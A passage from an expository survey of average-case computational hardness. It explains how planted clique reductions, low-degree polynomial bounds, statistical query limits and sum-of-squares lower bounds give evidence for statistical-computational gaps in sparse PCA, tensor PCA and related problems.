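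The proven guarantees involve large constants. With θ close to 1 and an error rate of 5%, Berthet and Rigollet's theorems apply to the example only above about 440,000 samples for exhaustive search and about 170 million for semidefinite programming. The second figure is far more than ordinary PCA needs. The sample sizes in the table therefore show how the requirements grow, but they are not a guide to how many samples a particular study needs.

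### The full phase diagram

Sparse PCA has several parameters, so its impossible, hard and easy regions form a map. Wein draws it for a number of samples proportional to the number of variables, with k = p^a and θ = p^b:

- Exact recovery is impossible if b is below (a − 1)/2, which corresponds to θ below √(k/m).
- It is easy if b is above a − 1/2, where thresholding works, or above 0, where ordinary PCA works.
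- No known polynomial-time algorithm succeeds in between.

The next table applies these rules to a million samples of a million variables, again without constants and logarithms.

| Active variables k | Smallest θ for any method | Smallest θ for known fast methods | Fast method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.01 | Thresholding |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | Thresholding |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 1 | Either |
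| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 | Ordinary PCA |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 1 | Ordinary PCA |

The hard region is widest when k is near √p. It narrows for smaller k, where there are fewer sets to search, and for larger k, where sparsity helps little even with unlimited computing time.

Ordinary PCA has a sharp threshold at θ = √(p/m). If θ exceeds this by any fixed percentage, the top eigenvalue reveals the signal in polynomial time. Just below the threshold, the best known algorithms take time of about e^(k²/p), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. This is polynomial up to k of about √p and then rises steadily. Finding 10,000 active variables among a million would take about 10^43 steps, which is infeasible but still far fewer than checking all of the roughly 10^24,000 sets of 10,000 variables.

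Some evidence of a signal remains even there. The sum of the variables' variances is θ higher on average when a direction is hidden, with a standard deviation of √(2p/m). For θ = 0.5 and m = p, a guess based on this sum is right about 57% of the time. The task that is hard below the sharp threshold is therefore strong detection, in which the probability of error must tend to zero.

### From a graph to a table of data

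A better algorithm may exist that nobody has found. Berthet and Rigollet linked sparse PCA to planted clique with a reduction, a fast procedure that turns inputs of planted clique into inputs of sparse PCA, so that solving sparse PCA also solves planted clique.

Reductions between random problems are harder to construct than reductions between worst-case problems. A worst-case reduction may produce any instances of the target problem, however atypical. A reduction from planted clique to sparse PCA has to turn random graphs into data that look like pure noise, and graphs with a planted clique into data that look like noise with a sparse direction. It must use the same procedure for both, because the kind of graph is unknown. If no test can tell its output from the intended distributions with an advantage of more than δ, an algorithm for sparse PCA with total error ε gives an algorithm for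 planted clique with total error at most ε + δ.

Berthet and Rigollet start from a graph with n vertices and possibly a clique of K members. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Pick m vertices at random to serve as samples, and pick half of all the vertices, from the remainder, to serve as variables.
2. Make a table with one column per sample and one row per variable. Write +1 where the two vertices have a link and −1 where they do not.
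3. Add rows of fair coin flips until the table has p rows, then shuffle the rows and columns.
4. Toss a coin for each column, and on tails reverse every sign in it.

The first step uses different vertices for the samples and the variables, so each pair of vertices appears at most once in the table. If the graph is purely random, every entry of the table is an independent fair coin flip, and the variance is 1 in every direction.

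When the graph contains a planted clique, a column that belongs to a clique member has the same sign in every clique row, because all clique members are linked to one another. The coin toss in step 4 makes that sign positive or negative at random. The rows still average zero, but the clique rows vary together, as the active variables do in sparse PCA.

The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Choose k of the clique rows and let v have weight 1/√k on each of them. In a column that belongs to a clique member, the k equal signs add up to k/√k = √k in size, so the squared value along v is k. In any other column the signs are independent and the squared value averages 1. A fraction K/n of the columns belongs to clique members, so the variance along v is

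1 + (k − 1)K/n.

The reduction therefore produces a signal of strength θ = (k − 1)K/n. If the graph has a million vertices and a clique of 500, one column in 2,000 belongs to the clique, and a direction with k = 200 has a variance of about 1.1.

When K is slightly smaller than √n and m is a fixed fraction of n, θ is slightly smaller than k/√m, the level at which the known fast methods stop working. Anyone with a fast test for noticeably weaker signals could convert a graph into a table, run the test, and detect a clique that the conjecture says no fast algorithm can detect. So if the conjecture holds, no polynomial-time test can succeed at θ = √(k^α/m) for any α below 2, up to a constant. Semidefinite programming succeeds at √(k² log p / m), which leaves hardly any room for improvement. Berthet and Rigollet estimate that a fast test needs a signal about √k times as strong as a test with unlimited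 computing time does, which amounts to needing about k times as many samples.

The theorem requires that there be more variables than samples and that k grow at least as fast as some small power of m. The second condition is unavoidable because exhaustive search takes polynomial time when k is fixed.

In *Optimal detection of sparse principal components in high dimension* (2012), the same two researchers had used planted clique to argue only that their semidefinite test could not do better, whereas the 2013 result covers every polynomial-time test. *Statistical and computational trade-offs in estimation of sparse principal components* (Wang, Berthet and Samworth, 2014) extended the argument from detecting the direction to estimating it.

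### Repairing the noise

Berthet and Rigollet's reduction produces data whose entries are all +1 or −1 rather than Gaussian. The extra variance comes from a few columns with very large values along v, whereas in the standard model every sample contributes a little. Berthet and Rigollet therefore defined the problem more broadly, requiring a test to work for every distribution whose measured variances fluctuate no more than those of well-behaved noise. This class includes both Gaussian data and the reduction's tables of signs. They argued that a useful test should be robust in this way. The result left open whether a fast test designed for exactly Gaussian data could do better.

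Converting each column separately into a Gaussian sample does not work, so a successful reduction has to mix the columns. A single column differs from pure noise only if its vertex belongs to the clique, which happens with probability K/n, and no processing can make two distributions easier to tell apart. A Gaussian sample with signal θ differs from noise by about θ, so θ could be at most about K/n, which is too weak for even an exhaustive search to detect.

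Gao, Ma and Zhou (2017) produced truly Gaussian samples, but with a signal of only k²/m. *Reducibility and Computational Lower Bounds for Problems with Planted Sparse Structure* (Brennan, Bresler and Huleihel, 2018) reached the same level for a stricter version of the problem. It replaced the entries of the table with Gaussian numbers, then applied a random rotation across the samples, which spreads the clique's few columns evenly over all of them. For k well above √m, the results matched the best algorithms. For smaller k, a signal of k²/m is weaker than the k/√m that fast methods need. With k = 100 and a million samples, k²/m equals the statistical threshold of 0.01, so the reduction gives no evidence of a gap there.

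Brennan and Bresler identified where the signal was being lost. A clique shows up in both the rows and the columns of the graph's matrix, whereas a table of samples has structure only among its variables. They therefore turned the graph into the measured covariance matrix of the samples, which has structure along both axes. A count of squared signal shows the difference:

- The clique contributes about k² to the graph's matrix.
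- Samples with signal θ contain a total of about mθ. Setting this equal to k² gives θ = k²/m.
- The covariance matrix, scaled so that its noise has size 1, contains about mθ². Setting this equal to k² gives θ = k/√m, the level at which fast methods stop.

Their reduction makes several independent noisy copies of the graph, turns the entries into Gaussian numbers, and combines the copies into a matrix very close to a genuine covariance matrix. It must also fill in the diagonal, which is empty in a graph's matrix but has slightly larger entries for active variables in a covariance matrix. Because the vertices that need the larger entries are unknown, the reduction places the matrix at random inside a bigger one, where the added diagonal entries look like noise. Finally, it multiplies the square root of the covariance matrix by part of a random rotation, which yields samples with the right distribution.

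This settled the standard Gaussian model for small k under a weaker assumption than the usual one. If finding cliques is hard only up to size n^α, for some α below 1/2, sparse PCA is still hard right up to the level of the known fast methods, as long as k is at most about m^(α/3) and p^α. A fast algorithm for finding cliques of n^0.4 members would therefore leave the evidence for a gap intact for very sparse directions. Conversely, even a modest improvement on the known algorithms for very sparse PCA would make it easy to find cliques smaller than any fixed power of n. The earlier reductions stopped showing any gap once α fell to 1/3.

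A second theorem in the same paper, combined with the 2018 results, covers the other sparsity levels. It assumes the usual conjecture and a version of the model in which k and θ may vary slightly.

### What a reduction proves

A reduction from planted clique to another problem proves that if planted clique is hard for all polynomial-time algorithms, so is the other problem. This covers algorithms that nobody has thought of yet. *Efficient reductions from a Gaussian source with applications to statistical-computational tradeoffs* (2025) contrasts this with proofs that a particular family of algorithms fails. Such proofs don't rule out an algorithm from outside the family.

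The premise remains unproven. If it is false, we lose an argument for the hardness of sparse PCA, but the problem could still be hard, because the reduction runs in only one direction. The implication also applies only to the distribution that the reduction produces, as the trouble with Gaussian noise showed.

Planted clique is also a weak starting point for claims about very long running times. Exhaustive search finds a planted clique in time n to a power of order log n, so a reduction from planted clique cannot rule out an equally fast algorithm for sparse PCA. The best known algorithms for sparse PCA are much slower than that in parts of the hard region. Reductions also have not reproduced sharp thresholds such as the one for ordinary PCA, and Wein lists this as a question for future work.

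### The web of reductions

Brennan and colleagues built a web of reductions from planted clique to other problems. These include planted independent set, where the hidden group has no internal links, as well as finding an unusually dense group in a network and finding a block of raised values in a noisy matrix. Other researchers have added reductions to problems about approximate Nash equilibria in games and to checking whether a measurement matrix is suitable for compressed sensing, which reconstructs signals from few measurements. *Average-case hardness of Betti number estimation* (2026) adds the problem of estimating Betti numbers, which count the holes of each dimension in a geometric shape.

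This web of reductions also strengthens the case for the planted clique conjecture. A fast algorithm for any of these problems in its hard region would yield one for planted clique, so researchers on games, networks or matrices who have tried and failed to find such an algorithm have in effect been testing the conjecture too.

Small changes to a problem can mean that the reductions no longer cover it. Brennan and colleagues noticed that in the less sparse part of the phase diagram, the difficulty depends on whether the nonzero entries of v all have the same sign. If they do, the covariances between active variables are all positive, and summing the entries of the covariance matrix reveals them. With a million samples, a million variables and k = 10,000, this works once the signal reaches about 0.1, whereas the fast methods for mixed signs need about 1.

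Some reductions run in both directions, which lets researchers transfer algorithms as well as hardness between two problems. *Computational Equivalence of Spiked Covariance and Spiked Wigner Models via Gram-Schmidt Perturbation* (2025) connects the sample-based model of PCA in this way with one in which the data are a single symmetric noise matrix plus a hidden direction.

In 2018 Bandeira and colleagues wrote that reductions were limited to problems fairly similar to planted clique. Wein still sees this limit in 2025, though researchers have widened the range by starting from other assumptions. *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage* (2020) starts from a version of planted clique that reveals some information about the clique's position. For example, the vertices may come in K labelled groups, with exactly one clique member in each. This extra structure makes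 it easier to build reductions to problems that look less like planted clique. But the extra information might also help an algorithm, so assuming that this version is hard is a stronger assumption than the ordinary conjecture.

Another option is to hide the clique in a hypergraph, where each link joins three or more vertices. Maleki and colleagues describe the hardness of finding it as a possible unifying assumption for problems with higher-order data. It is not known whether this assumption is equivalent to the ordinary planted clique conjecture.

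### Starting from lattices

Another line of work starts not from planted clique but from problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding a shortest nonzero vector in a lattice, even approximately, appears to be very hard in high dimensions, and cryptographers base encryption on this difficulty. Unlike planted clique, certain lattice problems are hard on average if they are hard in the worst case. As *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026) recounts, Ajtai showed that an algorithm that works on typical inputs of these problems would yield one that works on every input.

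Regev used this connection for learning with errors (LWE), a problem about noisy linear equations. The secret is a list of d whole numbers between 0 and q − 1. Each sample gives d random coefficients and the sum of the secret numbers weighted by those coefficients, with a small error added, but shows only the sum's remainder after division by q. School algebra would recover the secret if there were no errors, but the best known algorithms for the noisy problem are far too slow when d is large.

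Regev proved that a fast algorithm for LWE would give a fast quantum algorithm for approximating the hardest lattice problems. *Beyond LWE* (2026) lists later versions of this result that avoid quantum computers. Peikert's version needs an exponentially large q. Brakerski and colleagues reduced q to polynomial size, but theirs needs a larger d.

To connect LWE to statistical problems, researchers use a continuous version of it. The inputs are Gaussian, and each label is computed by multiplying the input's position along a hidden direction by a frequency γ, adding a little noise, and keeping only the fractional part. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) explains that the hardness of this problem carries over to learning a periodic neuron, a function that rises and falls like a wave along one hidden direction. In dimension ℓ,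 fitting a polynomial of degree about γ² detects the pattern in time ℓ^(O(γ²)). Under the standard belief about LWE, no algorithm can detect it in time below ℓ^(γ^(2−δ)), for any fixed δ above zero, so polynomial fitting is close to the best possible method.

*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) uses the same continuous problem to show hardness for halfspaces, which are rules that divide the inputs with a flat boundary. Wein adds the symmetric binary perceptron, an example with nothing hidden in it, where the task is to find a list of +1s and −1s that satisfies many random constraints.

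These results depend on lattice problems being hard, which is also unproven. *Beyond LWE* considers what cryptographers could still rely on if someone efficiently solved the dihedral coset problem, a quantum computing problem closely related to LWE.

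## Proofs that whole families of fast algorithms fail

A proof that a family of algorithms fails does not need to assume, as a reduction does, that some other problem is hard. It specifies what an algorithm may do, such as compute a polynomial or average a function over the data, and shows that no algorithm within those limits solves the problem.

### What P versus NP would leave open

Researchers settle for such partial results because even a proof that P differs from NP would not establish any average-case gap. It would show only that some problems are hard on their worst inputs, and those problems can still be easy on nearly all typical inputs.

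To exclude this possibility, someone would have to show that an algorithm for typical inputs of one problem yields an algorithm for all inputs of an NP-hard problem such as 3-SAT. The natural approach is to find a procedure that solves any 3-SAT formula by repeatedly calling the typical-case algorithm. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) survey the obstacles to this in *Average-Case Complexity*. Under standard assumptions, no such procedure can work if it fixes all its calls in advance. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved this for calls that each look like a typical random input, and Bogdanov and Trevisan extended the result to arbitrary calls. A procedure might still succeed if it chose each call based on earlier answers, or if it inspected the code of the algorithm it calls.

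Proving that some problem in NP is hard on typical inputs would not be enough either. Levin showed that if any such problem exists, then one particular problem about simulating programs is also hard on random inputs. That problem is artificial, and Bogdanov and Trevisan call extending the theory to natural problems an outstanding open question.

### Polynomials as algorithms

The most widely applicable family consists of low-degree polynomials. For planted clique, each pair of vertices has a variable that is +1 if they are linked and −1 if not. A polynomial is a sum of products of these variables, and its degree is the largest number of variables in any product. Counting links takes a polynomial of degree 1, counting triangles takes degree 3, and counting cliques of 34 vertices takes degree 561, because each such clique contains 561 pairs. To detect a clique, an algorithm computes the polynomial's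 value and compares it with a cutoff.

This works if the polynomial's average differs between planted and null inputs by much more than its typical fluctuation. Wein says a polynomial strongly separates the two distributions if the difference between the averages, divided by the larger of the two standard deviations, grows without limit as n grows, and weakly separates them if this ratio stays above some fixed positive number. Strong separation guarantees strong detection, because a cutoff midway between the averages then errs with probability tending to zero.

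To prove that no polynomial separates the distributions, researchers bound a simpler ratio called the advantage. For degree D it is

Adv(D) = max E_planted[f] / √(E_null[f²]),

where E denotes an average and the maximum runs over all polynomials f of degree at most D. A constant polynomial scores 1, so the advantage is never smaller than that. If it stays bounded as n grows, no polynomial of degree D strongly separates the distributions. If it tends to 1, none even weakly separates them.

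The advantage has an exact formula when we can write every polynomial in terms of building blocks h₀ = 1, h₁, h₂ and so on that are uncorrelated under the null distribution and have an average square of 1. Suppose f is the sum of the terms cᵢhᵢ. Then E_null[f²] is the sum of the cᵢ², and E_planted[f] is the sum of the cᵢ·E_planted[hᵢ]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best choice makes each cᵢ proportional to E_planted[hᵢ], which gives

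Adv(D)² = 1 + Σ (E_planted[hᵢ])²,

with the sum running over all building blocks of degree 1 to D. The problem reduces to computing one average for each building block.

### The planted clique calculation

For a random graph, the building blocks are edge patterns like those Kunisky and Mao count. The value of a pattern is the product of the signs of its vertex pairs. In pure noise, this value has an average of 0 and an average square of 1. Two different patterns are uncorrelated because at least one vertex pair belongs to only one of them, and that pair's sign is a fair coin flip.

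Now plant a clique of k vertices, and take a pattern that touches v vertices. If all v belong to the clique, every sign is +1 and so is the product. If any of them lies outside, at least one sign is still a fair coin flip, so the product averages zero. The planted average is therefore the probability that the clique contains all v vertices:

k(k − 1)···(k − v + 1) / n(n − 1)···(n − v + 1) ≤ (k/n)^v.

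The formula for the advantage uses the square, (k/n)^(2v). There are about n^v/v! ways to choose v vertices. Write G for the number of patterns that touch all of a given v vertices. The total contribution of patterns on v vertices is then about

(n^v / v!) · G · (k/n)^(2v) = (G / v!) · (k²/n)^v.

The threshold at √n comes from the factor k²/n, which is below 1 exactly when k is below √n. Kunisky and Mao's algorithms use the same expression for a chosen family of patterns, but the sum here includes every pattern of the allowed degree, so it limits every polynomial of that degree. The table gives the contributions for a graph with a million vertices.

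| Vertices v | Patterns G | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.7 | 670,000 |
| 4 | 41 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.7 | 170 million |
| 5 | 768 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.4 | 64 billion |

The row for two vertices corresponds to counting links, and the square root of each entry in that row is the average surplus of links divided by the standard deviation.

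With k = 100, larger patterns at first contribute less. But the number of patterns on v vertices grows like 2^(v(v−1)/2), which eventually outpaces any fixed factor raised to the power v, so the contributions start to rise again at about 11 vertices and pass 1 at about 22. A typical pattern on 22 vertices has more than 100 edges, so only polynomials of very high degree include it.

Limiting the degree removes these dense patterns, because a polynomial of degree D includes only patterns with at most D edges. Patterns on many more than √D vertices must therefore be sparse, which keeps their number down. Mao shows that the full sum tends to zero if k is at most n^(1/2−ε) for a fixed ε > 0 and D grows more slowly than (log n / log log n)². Under these conditions, no such polynomial even weakly separates planted from purely random graphs. But when k is well above √n, counting links is enough for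 strong separation.

Mao also obtains the statistical threshold from the same sum by dropping the limit on degree. The patterns can then have up to k vertices, and those with v vertices together contribute at most (2^(k/2)·k²/n)^v, which is small when k is at most (2 − ε) log₂ n. The limit is therefore 2 log₂ n for an unrestricted test, which can use all the patterns, and √n for a low-degree polynomial, which can use only those with few edges.

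A similar result holds for recovery. Suppose a polynomial estimates whether a particular vertex belongs to the clique, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Always answering k/n gives a mean squared error of about k/n. Wein reports that when k = n^a and a is below 1/2, polynomials in the same range of degrees reduce this error by at most a vanishing fraction. When a is above 1/2, a polynomial of constant degree reduces the error enough to identify the whole clique.

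The range of degrees is close to the largest possible. Exhaustive search looks for cliques of order log n vertices, which have order log² n edges, so a polynomial of degree about log² n should do as well as exhaustive search. In many other problems, success in the hard region appears to require degrees as large as a fixed power of n. Wein therefore describes planted clique as among the easiest of the hard problems.

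Even for polynomials, these theorems leave one kind of test that researchers have not yet ruled out. A polynomial that occasionally takes enormous values can have too large a standard deviation to separate the distributions, yet its value can still fall on the correct side of a cutoff nearly every time. Wein knows of no natural problem in which such tests do better than separation would predict.

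### From degree to running time

*Computational Barriers to Estimation from Low-Degree Polynomials* (2020) notes that a polynomial of degree D in n variables has about n^D terms, so adding them up takes about n^D time. Polynomials of constant degree can therefore be evaluated in polynomial time if their coefficients are easy to compute. But other fast algorithms may succeed where low-degree polynomials fail. For example, the determinant of an n × n matrix is a polynomial of degree n, which is far too high for the theorems above to cover, yet a computer can evaluate it quickly.

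*Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (2019) states an informal conjecture that, in natural noisy problems, polynomials of degree about log n do at least as well as any polynomial-time algorithm. More generally, degree D should correspond to a running time of about n^D, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The conjecture is a heuristic, and a precise version that Hopkins stated in his doctoral thesis has since turned out to be false.

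The choice of log n comes from spectral methods, which use the top eigenvalue or eigenvector of a matrix. Take a matrix whose n eigenvalues all lie between −1 and 1 for pure noise, while a planted structure adds one eigenvalue of 1 + ε. The sum of the eigenvalues raised to an even power q equals the trace of the matrix's qth power, which is a polynomial of degree q in the matrix entries. For noise the sum is at most n, and for a planted input it is at least (1 + ε)^q. The planted eigenvalue therefore dominates once q exceeds

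ln n / ln(1 + ε).

For a clique of 2,000 in the million-vertex graph, the top eigenvalue is 1.25 times that of pure noise, so a polynomial of degree 62 is enough to detect the clique. For recovery, multiplying a starting vector by the matrix about log n times is again enough to bring it close to the top eigenvector. Polynomials of constant degree would not cover these methods.

The argument works only if the planted eigenvalue exceeds the others in absolute value by a fixed percentage. If the margin shrinks as n grows, the necessary degree rises above log n. A large negative eigenvalue can also hide the planted one, because even powers remove the sign.

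Wein lists dozens of problems in which the degree needed matches the best known running time. In sparse PCA with k active variables out of p, one of the more detailed examples, no polynomial of degree much smaller than k²/p achieves strong separation just below the sharp threshold for ordinary PCA. This lower bound matches the best known algorithms, which run in time about e^(k²/p). The evidence is less complete for such long running times than for polynomial time, because researchers have mostly not proved that polynomials of the matching degree succeed.

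*On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique* (2025) proves that if the planted clique conjecture holds, no polynomial-time test has a larger advantage over guessing than low-degree polynomials allow. That limit is tiny, and counting the graph's links already reaches it, up to a factor that tends to 1 as the graph grows.

### Algorithms that see only averages

A statistical query algorithm submits functions with values between 0 and 1 and receives their approximate averages over the data distribution, but never sees individual examples. If a function's true average is p, the answer to a query with the precision of t samples may be off by up to the larger of 1/t and √(p(1 − p)/t), which is roughly the error in an average over t real examples. The model limits only access to the data, so an algorithm may do any amount of computation between queries and may submit functions that are infeasible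 to compute.

Kearns introduced the model to design learning algorithms that tolerate noise. Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues extended it beyond learning in *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques* (2012). They point out that most standard methods, including gradient descent, principal component analysis and simulated annealing, have a version that uses only averages. Gradient descent, for example, adjusts a model in a direction computed by averaging over examples. The only exception they knew of was Gaussian elimination.

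An ordinary graph is a single input, so it provides no distribution of examples to average over. Feldman and colleagues therefore used a bipartite version of planted clique, with n vertices on the left, n on the right, and links only between the two sides. Each sample lists the links of one left vertex as n bits. With probability 1 − k/n, all the bits are fair coin flips. With probability k/n, the vertex belongs to the clique, and its bits for the k clique members on the right are all 1. A full graph corresponds to n samples.

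The bit for a right-hand clique member is 1 with probability 1/2 + k/(2n), instead of 1/2. The average of t coin flips fluctuates by 1/(2√t), so the shift becomes visible once t is about n²/k². A graph has only n samples, which is enough exactly when k is at least √n. For a clique of 100 with n = 1,000,000, the averages would need to be as precise as averages over 100 million samples, a hundred times as many as the graph has.

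Feldman and colleagues proved that no statistical query algorithm does much better. If k is at most n^(1/2−δ) for a fixed δ > 0, and each query is as precise as an estimate from n^(2−δ)/k² samples, the number of queries needed is n raised to a power of order log n. The result covers both detection and recovery. The survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) presents it as part of the reason nobody has improved on √n for decades.

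The proof measures how much a query about one possible clique reveals about others. Let S and T be two possible sets of right-hand members. Relative to pure noise, the correlation between their distributions is

(k/n)² · (2^s − 1),

where s is the number of members they share. Two sets with no members in common have zero correlation. Now suppose each query has the precision of n²/(rk²) samples. One query can then expose a whole family of sets only if their average correlation is about rk²/n², which requires them to share about log₂ r members with one another. But at most a fraction (k²/n)^s of all sets share s or more members with a given set. Each query therefore eliminates only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, and the algorithm needs about (n/k²)^(log₂ r) queries.

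Much less precise queries are enough if an algorithm can make any number of them. For each set of log₂ n right-hand vertices, it can query how often a sample has a 1 in all of those positions. This works with the precision that 25n/k samples would give, or 250,000 in the example, but the number of sets is again n to a power of order log n. The model therefore has its own statistical–computational gap, which Feldman and colleagues proved without assuming that any problem is hard.

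### Proofs made of squares

The sum-of-squares method searches for a short algebraic proof that a graph has no clique of k vertices. Each vertex i has a variable xᵢ that is 1 if the vertex belongs to the supposed clique and 0 otherwise. Three conditions describe the clique: xᵢ² = xᵢ for every vertex, xᵢxⱼ = 0 for every unlinked pair, and the xᵢ add up to k. The method looks for a contradiction between these conditions and the fact that a sum of squares can't be negative.

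The eigenvalue bound is a simple example. Let A be the graph's matrix of +1s and −1s, and suppose its largest eigenvalue is at most 2√n. Then the expression

2√n · Σ xᵢ² − Σ Aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

is a sum of squares. For a clique of k members it equals 2√n·k − k(k − 1), which is negative if k exceeds 2√n + 1. For a typical random graph with a million vertices, this rules out cliques of more than about 2,000 members.

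This proof has degree 2. Proofs of degree d may use products of up to d variables. Higher degrees are more powerful, but finding a proof of degree d takes time of about n to a power of order d. *Sum-of-squares lower bounds for planted clique* (Meka, Potechin and Wigderson, 2015) gave the first limits on the method for this problem, but only for clique sizes up to about n^(1/d), so a method of constant degree might still have found cliques of size n^0.01.

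Barak, Hopkins and colleagues (2016), in *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem*, closed off this possibility. They proved that for some constant c, a degree-d proof fails on nearly all random graphs to rule out a clique of size

n^(1/2 − c·√(d/log n)).

The exponent approaches 1/2 whenever d grows more slowly than log n, so the result covers every constant degree, and therefore every polynomial-time version of the method, as well as some versions with longer running times. The bound is smaller than √n by a factor of e^(c√(d·log n)), which grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. The bound is purely asymptotic. If c were 1, it would be less than one vertex for d = 4 and a graph with a million vertices.

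Barak and colleagues ruled out a proof of degree d by building a table of false averages. The table assigns a number to every product of up to d variables, as though someone had averaged that product over many cliques of the given size. The random graph contains no such cliques, but the numbers satisfy all the clique conditions, and every square gets a nonnegative value. If a proof of degree d existed, applying the table to it would give a nonnegative number where the proof requires a negative one, so no such proof can exist.

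Barak and colleagues chose the numbers in the table by considering an observer with limited computing time. In a graph with a planted clique, each vertex is either a member or not, but this observer can't work out which. Its best estimate of the chance that a vertex is a member starts at k/n and rises if the vertex has many links. They required the table to match the true planted averages for every low-degree polynomial in the links and the membership variables. This condition, which they call pseudo-calibration, almost completely determines the table. Earlier tables followed strict rules, such as giving zero to any set that is not a clique, but did not reflect weaker regularities, such as the extra links of clique members.

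The theorem is about refutation. It also rules out the obvious way to use sum-of-squares for detection, which is to compare the largest clique size the method cannot exclude in each kind of graph. But detection could be easier than refutation, so the theorem alone does not show that detection is hard.

### Search by small steps

Local search keeps a candidate solution and improves it through small changes. In 1992 Jerrum studied a version called the Metropolis process, which starts from a clique, possibly an empty one, and repeatedly picks a random vertex. If the vertex is outside the clique and linked to all its members, the process adds it. If the vertex is already a member, the process removes it with a fixed probability, so it can back out of dead ends.

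Jerrum proved that if the planted clique has n^α vertices with α below 1/2, the Metropolis process has a starting point from which it takes more than polynomial time to reach even a clique of (1 + ε) log₂ n vertices. Researchers took this as early evidence for a computational threshold at √n. However, Jerrum had not shown that the process works above √n, and his theorem did not identify a starting point from which it fails.

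Thirty years later, *Almost-Linear Planted Cliques Elude the Metropolis Process* (2022) addressed both points. The process fails even for planted cliques of n^α members with α arbitrarily close to 1, and it fails when started from the empty clique. Counting links easily finds cliques this large. Jerrum's result therefore describes a weakness of this process and is poor evidence that planted clique itself is hard below √n.

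The overlap gap property is a more general obstacle to local search. It appeared in work on finding large independent sets, which are groups of vertices with no links among them, in sparse random graphs. Any two such sets above a certain size share either many vertices or few, never an intermediate number. Some algorithms change their output only slightly when the graph changes slightly. As the links are redrawn a few at a time until the graph is completely new, such an algorithm's output should gradually go from large to small overlap with the original solution, passing through an intermediate overlap. If the gap persists throughout this sequence of graphs, the algorithm can't keep producing large sets.

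Such arguments apply to message passing and low-degree polynomials as well as local search. They are the only known way to prove that low-degree polynomials fail at optimisation problems with no planted solution, such as Karp's problem of finding cliques larger than log₂ n in a random graph. Low-degree polynomials fail to find cliques of (1 + ε) log₂ n vertices, so they can do little better than Karp's greedy method.

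A problem with an overlap gap is not always hard. Wein cites a shortest-path example that has an overlap gap, but standard algorithms solve it quickly and low-degree polynomials also succeed.

### Where the families agree

For planted clique, low-degree polynomials, statistical queries and sum-of-squares proofs all reach their limits at clique sizes near √n. Their limits also coincide in many other problems. In *Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent*, Brennan, Bresler and colleagues (2020) remark that this agreement looks like a miracle, and they explain part of it.

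Their theorem concerns detection from many independent samples. If a statistical query algorithm succeeds with far fewer than 2^(q/2) queries, each with the precision of m/3 samples, then some polynomial of degree at most q² also distinguishes the two distributions, using 4qm samples. Conversely, if a polynomial of degree q succeeds with m samples, then the statistical dimension, the measure of correlation behind most lower bounds for statistical queries, is at most 2 to a power of order q. The usual argument therefore can't prove that the problem needs many more queries than that. The converse doesn't provide a query algorithm, so the theorem connects two methods of proving hardness more than two kinds of algorithm.

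The theorem of Brennan and colleagues excludes problems in which a complicated function of very few samples gives the answer. Ordinary planted clique is such a problem if a whole graph counts as one sample. A statistical query may be any function of a sample, so a single query can test whether the graph contains a clique of k vertices. That query solves detection, although low-degree polynomials fail. The theorem covers most problems with many samples once a little random noise is added.

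They also found a way to include planted clique. They replace the single graph with m denser graphs that all contain the same clique, with a signal too weak to reveal it from only a few of them. If two vertices that are not both in the clique are linked with probability p in the original graph, they are linked with probability p^(1/m) in each new graph, so the links common to all m graphs have the original density. This version is as hard as the original, both statistically and computationally, whereas the difficulty of other versions with many samples can depend on how a sample is defined.

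The low-degree method also grew out of work on sum-of-squares. Barak and colleagues calculated the advantage as one step in their proof, where it controls whether the false averages are consistently scaled. Researchers later noticed that this step alone predicted thresholds well and was far easier to carry out than the full proof. They have conjectured, but not proved, that sum-of-squares fails at detection whenever low-degree polynomials do, for a suitable class of problems.

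The three proofs share much of their mathematics, so their agreement at √n is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated proofs would be. Each still adds something, since the statistical-query bound holds even when an algorithm can do unlimited computation on the averages, and the sum-of-squares bound covers refutation by a powerful form of convex optimisation. No theorem shows that the failure of low-degree polynomials rules out convex optimisation or random-walk methods in general.

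### Where they disagree

The clearest disagreement concerns tensor PCA, a version of principal component analysis for an n × n × n cube of numbers. Entry (i, j, k) is standard normal noise plus a signal of λxᵢxⱼxₖ, where x is a hidden list of n numbers whose squares add up to 1. The task is to recover x. The table compares the thresholds with those for planted clique, leaving out constants and logarithms except in the first row.

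| Method | Planted clique: size k | Tensor PCA: signal λ |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computation | 2 log₂ n | √n |
| Best known fast algorithms | √n | n^(3/4) |
| Low-degree polynomials | √n | n^(3/4) |
| Sum-of-squares | √n | n^(3/4) |
| Statistical queries | √n (bipartite version) | above n^(3/4) |
| Simple local search | n^(2/3) or higher | n |

Gradient methods for tensor PCA search for a unit vector u that maximises the sum of the entries weighted by uᵢuⱼuₖ. A random starting vector has an overlap of only about 1/√n with x. The signal's pull towards x is proportional to λ times the square of this overlap, or λ/n, while the noise adds a pull of about 1 towards or away from x. The search can therefore find the right direction only once λ is about n. Below that level, noise dominates the landscape around the starting point, so an argument based on the landscape would predict that the problem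 is hard.

A simple spectral method succeeds with a much weaker signal than gradient methods need. It cuts the cube into n slices and writes each slice as one row of n² numbers, giving an n × n² matrix in which the signal forms a single direction of strength λ. By a standard result, such a direction stands out from the noise in an a × b matrix once its strength exceeds (ab)^(1/4), which here is n^(3/4). For n = 10,000, the spectral method needs a signal of about 1,000, compared with 10,000 for gradient methods and about 100 for exhaustive search.

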